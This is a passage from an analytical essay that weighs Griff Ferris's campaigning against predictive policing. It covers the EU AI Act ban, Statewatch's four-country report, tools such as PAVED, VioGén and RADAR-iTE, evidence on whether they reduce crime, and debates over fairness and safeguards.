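Fair Trials says it first called for a ban in 2021 and led the campaign with EDRi. The campaign plausibly had some influence, since Parliament added a ban on crime prediction that was not in the Commission's draft. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, said predictive policing "goes against the presumption of innocence", which was Fair Trials' central argument.

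But MEPs could have reached the same view without hearing from Fair Trials, because others had made similar criticisms earlier. Britain's equality regulator told the United Nations in March 2020 that predictive policing could magnify discrimination, and some American cities banned it.

Ferris's own contribution is even harder to measure. He spoke publicly for Fair Trials on the subject and led its work on AI, so he deserves some of the credit for putting the ban on the agenda. But more than 50 organisations backed the ban, and the public record does not show who persuaded which MEP or who drafted the amendment.

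The European Commission's example of the children's risk tool may be the most concrete evidence of the campaign's influence. It describes a system that assesses children on "their relationships with other people and their supposed risk levels", and the same words appear in the ProKid section of *Automating Injustice*. Officials may have taken them from Fair Trials, or both may have used an earlier source.

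## Crime prediction in four European countries: Statewatch

The AI Act's partial ban left out crime maps and possibly much of the simpler software that scores people. Ferris's next major work, *New Technology, Old Injustice*, covers both. He wrote it with Sofia Lyall, and it came out in June 2025, less than five months after the ban took effect. It brings together research from 2023 and 2024 by partner groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

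### Method and limits

The researchers interviewed developers, police officials and people the police had targeted. They also sent freedom of information requests and read contracts, internal evaluations and academic papers. Statewatch chose the four countries partly because it already knew that police there used crime prediction systems widely, so the findings don't show how common these systems are across Europe.

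Authorities in all four countries rejected or ignored requests for information, often citing commercial secrecy or national security. La Quadrature du Net's *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025), the French study behind the summary, reports that its researchers asked for the list of more than 600 social and economic indicators that developers said they had used. The national statistics institute replied that it knew nothing about their use in predictive policing. The interior ministry ignored the request, even after the official body that rules on access to documents had backed it.

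This kind of research works well for finding out which systems exist, roughly what data they use and what police do with the results, but it can't measure whether a system reduces crime. The partners also didn't test how often the tools were wrong, and the few error rates in the report come from other people's documents.

Ferris and Lyall also see "a clear trend" of police adopting more of these systems, but their examples only partly support this. In Germany, the number of federal states using hotspot software fell from six in 2018 to three. The French gendarmerie abandoned both of its systems, and Spain's National Police stopped using VeriPol, a tool for spotting false crime reports. Other projects were growing, such as i-Police, a large Belgian data platform.

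### Three systems, from data to police action

PAVED was a tool for forecasting car thefts and burglaries. The French gendarmerie, which mainly polices rural areas, tested it in 11 departments between October 2017 and April 2019. According to La Quadrature du Net, its developers had nine years of crime records and 687 social and economic indicators. They used regression, which estimates how closely one quantity follows others, to pick 15 of the indicators. The full list is still secret, but it included nationality and immigration, household income and level of education.

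Commanders used its heat map to decide how many officers to send to each zone. Forecasts for the next day were unreliable because new thefts took time to reach the database. The designer thought forecasts for the coming week were the best.

One unnamed source told the French researchers that, because of PAVED, a prosecutor had authorised gendarmes to stop vehicles near the marked areas and search some of them. If so, a forecast about a place became a reason to stop people driving through it. La Quadrature du Net qualified the claim with "if accurate", but Ferris and Lyall repeat it without that caution.

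Statewatch gives a misleading impression of a Spanish patrol-planning tool. It describes how the tool divided Madrid's residents by nationality and gave each group a "police contact goal", an amount of patrol time that depended on the group's size, which sounds like a quota for policing foreigners. In the paper Statewatch cites, *Towards social fairness in smart policing* (Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez, 2023), the goal is a fairness measure meant to stop patrols from falling too heavily on minorities.

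The model uses the number of reported thefts in each small area and census figures on where residents were born to combine the areas into patrol districts and divide officers' time among them. If it used only the theft figures, it would send most patrols to the places with the most thefts. The contact goal counters this by giving each birthplace group a share of patrol time equal to its share of the population.

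For example, a night shift with six districts and ten hours of patrol in each has 3,600 minutes of patrol. A group that makes up a tenth of the population has a goal of 360 minutes. The model calculates what fraction of its goal each group receives and is designed to raise the lowest fraction.

This measure protects small minorities from neglect much better than from over-policing, which is the harm Ferris is worried about. Suppose the small group lives where patrols are heaviest and gets 540 minutes, 50% more than its goal. Everyone else still gets 94% of theirs, so the fairness score is 0.94 out of 1, which looks excellent. If the small group got only 180 minutes, the score would drop to 0.5.

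It is also doubtful that police used this version. Statewatch says a patrol tool called P3-DSS is in national use. But Liberatore and colleagues tested the fairness model on three shifts from October 2012 and compared it with the districts police were using. Ferris and Lyall may have described an operational tool and a later research model as one system.

VioGén, also Spanish, scores the danger to people who report gender-based violence. An officer writes up the woman's account, and the software calculates a risk level from the officer's version. Police might phone to check on a woman at low risk, while for one at extreme risk they may watch her home or assign patrols to protect her. VioGén had assessed about 770,000 cases by September 2023. According to a 2014 doctoral thesis that Statewatch cites, officers follow the software's rating 95% of the time. This supports Fair Trials' earlier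 argument that human reviewers defer to software.

The case for a ban is harder to make for VioGén. Ferris and Lyall object that the score depends on what the officer writes down, and that the system misses women who never go to the police. Both complaints are about victims getting too little protection. The report doesn't show that officers would judge the danger better without the software.

### Why a law about AI misses many of the tools

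Ferris and Lyall's claim that most of these tools are not AI is hard to check. Statewatch gives no count, and the authorities withheld so many technical details that outsiders could not have examined every system. Some tools, including PAVED, do use machine learning, but the claim is still plausible because simple scoring is cheap and easy to explain, and police used it long before the current interest in AI.

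Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office uses RADAR-iTE to rank people whom police already regard as potential Islamist terrorists or their supporters. Assessors answer questions about a person's travel, contacts, private life and any violence or mental health problems, without meeting the person. The consequences can include surveillance, detention for up to several months without a conviction, and deportation. Police had assessed about 800 people this way since 2017.

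The name begins with the German for "rule-based analysis", which suggests a fixed scoring scheme rather than a system that learns from data. If that is right, a law about AI may not apply to it, even though its results can affect a person far more than a burglary map can. It is hard to tell how much the score itself adds, because police had already singled these people out before anyone filled in the questionnaire.

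One solution is to define a ban by what a tool does. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reported that the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban of this kind in a 2025 amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would have covered AI, automated decision-making, profiling and predictions based on a person's location.

A broad definition can also cover too much. Ferris and Lyall end by supporting a ban on "all uses of AI and algorithms" in law enforcement and criminal justice. Taken literally, that would include fingerprint-matching software. Elsewhere they ask for a ban on prediction, profiling and risk assessment, which is probably what they mean. Where no ban exists yet, they want testing before use, public information about each system and a way for people to challenge the results.

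### Structural racism and colonial origins

At Fair Trials, Ferris had said that prediction was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. In his statement for the 2025 launch, he put racism first, saying that profiling and prediction have their "roots in colonialism" and that police use the new tools to "maintain and reinforce" structural racism and violence. On this view, the software gives police a new way to do what they already did, so better software would not remove the harm.

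The colonial claim appears in Statewatch's press release, but Ferris and Lyall do not develop it in the report. Ferris could have cited, for example, the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871, under which British officials in India registered whole communities as habitual criminals. But showing that a particular French car-theft map is unjust requires evidence about police today, rather than about the origins of the practice.

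The report also cites France's human rights ombudsman, who found that young men perceived as Black or Arab were 20 times as likely to be stopped as the rest of the population. A Belgian interior minister told the senate in 2020 that police statistics are "first and foremost a reflection of police activity". The law lets police check people without concrete suspicion around Görlitzer Park in Berlin, which they have designated as a high-crime place. A residents' group there says the checks fall almost entirely on Black people and other minorities.

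The Berlin example supports what may be Ferris's best point in the launch statement, that these systems give police "the suspicion, the reasonable cause and the justification" to act. An officer may already want to stop someone because of their skin colour, which German law forbids, and a label on the whole neighbourhood gives the officer a lawful reason. However, the residents' account is not a statistical study. The special powers come from legislation, so banning the software would not necessarily remove them.

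Ferris's argument changed mostly in emphasis. *Automating Injustice* had already described biased records and feedback loops, and the 2022 open letter had called for a ban on predictions about places. The presumption of innocence still appears in 2025 but is less prominent. This is probably partly because of his employers, since Fair Trials works on the right to a fair trial and Statewatch on civil liberties more widely. His co-author may also have influenced the change. The new emphasis suits crime maps better, because a map doesn't identify individual suspects but can still lead to more policing of a whole community.

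### Does place-based prediction reduce crime?

Florian Gauthier, who designed PredVol, an earlier French tool for predicting car thefts, had a good argument for the police claim that forecasts make patrols more efficient. He compared maps of patrols and thefts in the Oise department and found that police rarely visited some areas with many thefts. In a case like that, police could use data to move officers away from places they patrol out of habit.

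Car theft is also well suited to prediction. Victims report over 90% of car thefts to the police, so the feedback loop that Ferris and Lyall describe should be fairly weak. PAVED's use of nationality and income data is a better reason for concern.

The most relevant evidence is a study of PAVED by two economists, Yann Lecorps and Gaspard Tissandier, who used national crime statistics to estimate the trial's effect. Car thefts fell by between 68 and 114 a year in each trial area, or roughly 750 to 1,250 across all 11. Burglaries did not change significantly. The fall in car thefts may have come from extra patrols rather than accurate forecasts. Ferris and Lyall do not discuss the study, but their French partner, La Quadrature du Net, does. It is the main evidence in the police's favour in the French research.

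The general idea of concentrating patrols where crime is high has better support. *Equity in the Police Districting Problem* (2021), in which Liberatore and colleagues present an earlier version of the Madrid model, cites research showing that this reduces crime. But police can find such places with a simple map of past offences. To justify the software, a study would have to compare patrols guided by forecasts with the same number of patrols guided by such a map or by local officers. As the French researchers describe it, the PAVED study did not make this comparison.

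PredVol's history suggests that the forecasts may add little. Its predictions seem mostly to have matched what officers already knew, and one source called it a "ridiculous experiment". Gauthier says the predictive feature was later dropped, leaving a plain crime map. The gendarmerie never published its reasons for shelving PAVED, so that decision doesn't prove that PAVED failed.

### The case for keeping the tools with safeguards

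Amnesty International found that at least 33 UK police forces had also used these systems, including 32 that used them to make predictions about places. In a March 2025 written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the policing minister Diana Johnson said AI could make policing more efficient and raise public confidence by improving how police prevent and investigate crime. She added that predictive policing "must always be subject to strong safeguards".

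The safeguards she listed were mainly principles that police chiefs agreed in 2023, along with existing duties such as the duty to consider equality. In a later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government promises technical testing to minimise bias and a public register of the AI tools police use. A register would meet one of Ferris and Lyall's demands, at least for tools that count as AI. In January 2026, however, Lord Katz, speaking for the government, opposed an amendment on police algorithms. He agreed that transparency mattered but said the proposed duty was not the best way to achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

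### Can anyone correct the data, and would it matter?

The two sides disagree partly about whether developers can remove the bias. The 2021 Madrid study is encouraging because Liberatore and colleagues found that their model could make patrols much fairer between groups with little loss of crime control. Their 2023 paper adds that the two aims conflict more where minorities live in the places with the most recorded crime, which is where a correction matters most.

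Both versions also assume that patrols affect everyone in an area equally. If officers on the same street mostly stop Black men, as the Berlin residents say, a fairer patrol map won't fix that. Deleting sensitive data may not be enough either, as Fair Trials had warned. Dutch police removed the number of "non-Western" residents from their crime forecasting system but kept income and benefits data.

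Predictive policing also has no single standard of fairness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates two forecasting methods in Baltimore, considers both whether groups get equal shares of police and whether each group's share of police matches its share of crime. No patrol plan can meet both standards when groups' shares of crime differ.

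A successful correction would not remove Ferris's objection. He and Lyall write that accuracy is "not a panacea", because an accurate system would still reproduce the discrimination in its data. More studies like the one on PAVED are therefore unlikely to change his mind, but they should matter to a government whose case depends on efficiency.

The most serious reply is that people in heavily policed areas are often victims of crime too. Liberatore and colleagues argue that withdrawing patrols there would leave minorities without protection. That is a good objection to cutting patrols, but banning forecasting software would not require police to cut them. Police would plan patrols using ordinary maps and their own judgement, though Ferris thinks that judgement is biased as well. Lyall, criticising a British project to predict who will commit murder, said the government should spend the money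 on "genuinely supportive welfare services". Neither she nor Ferris compares how much such spending would help victims with how much the patrols help them now.
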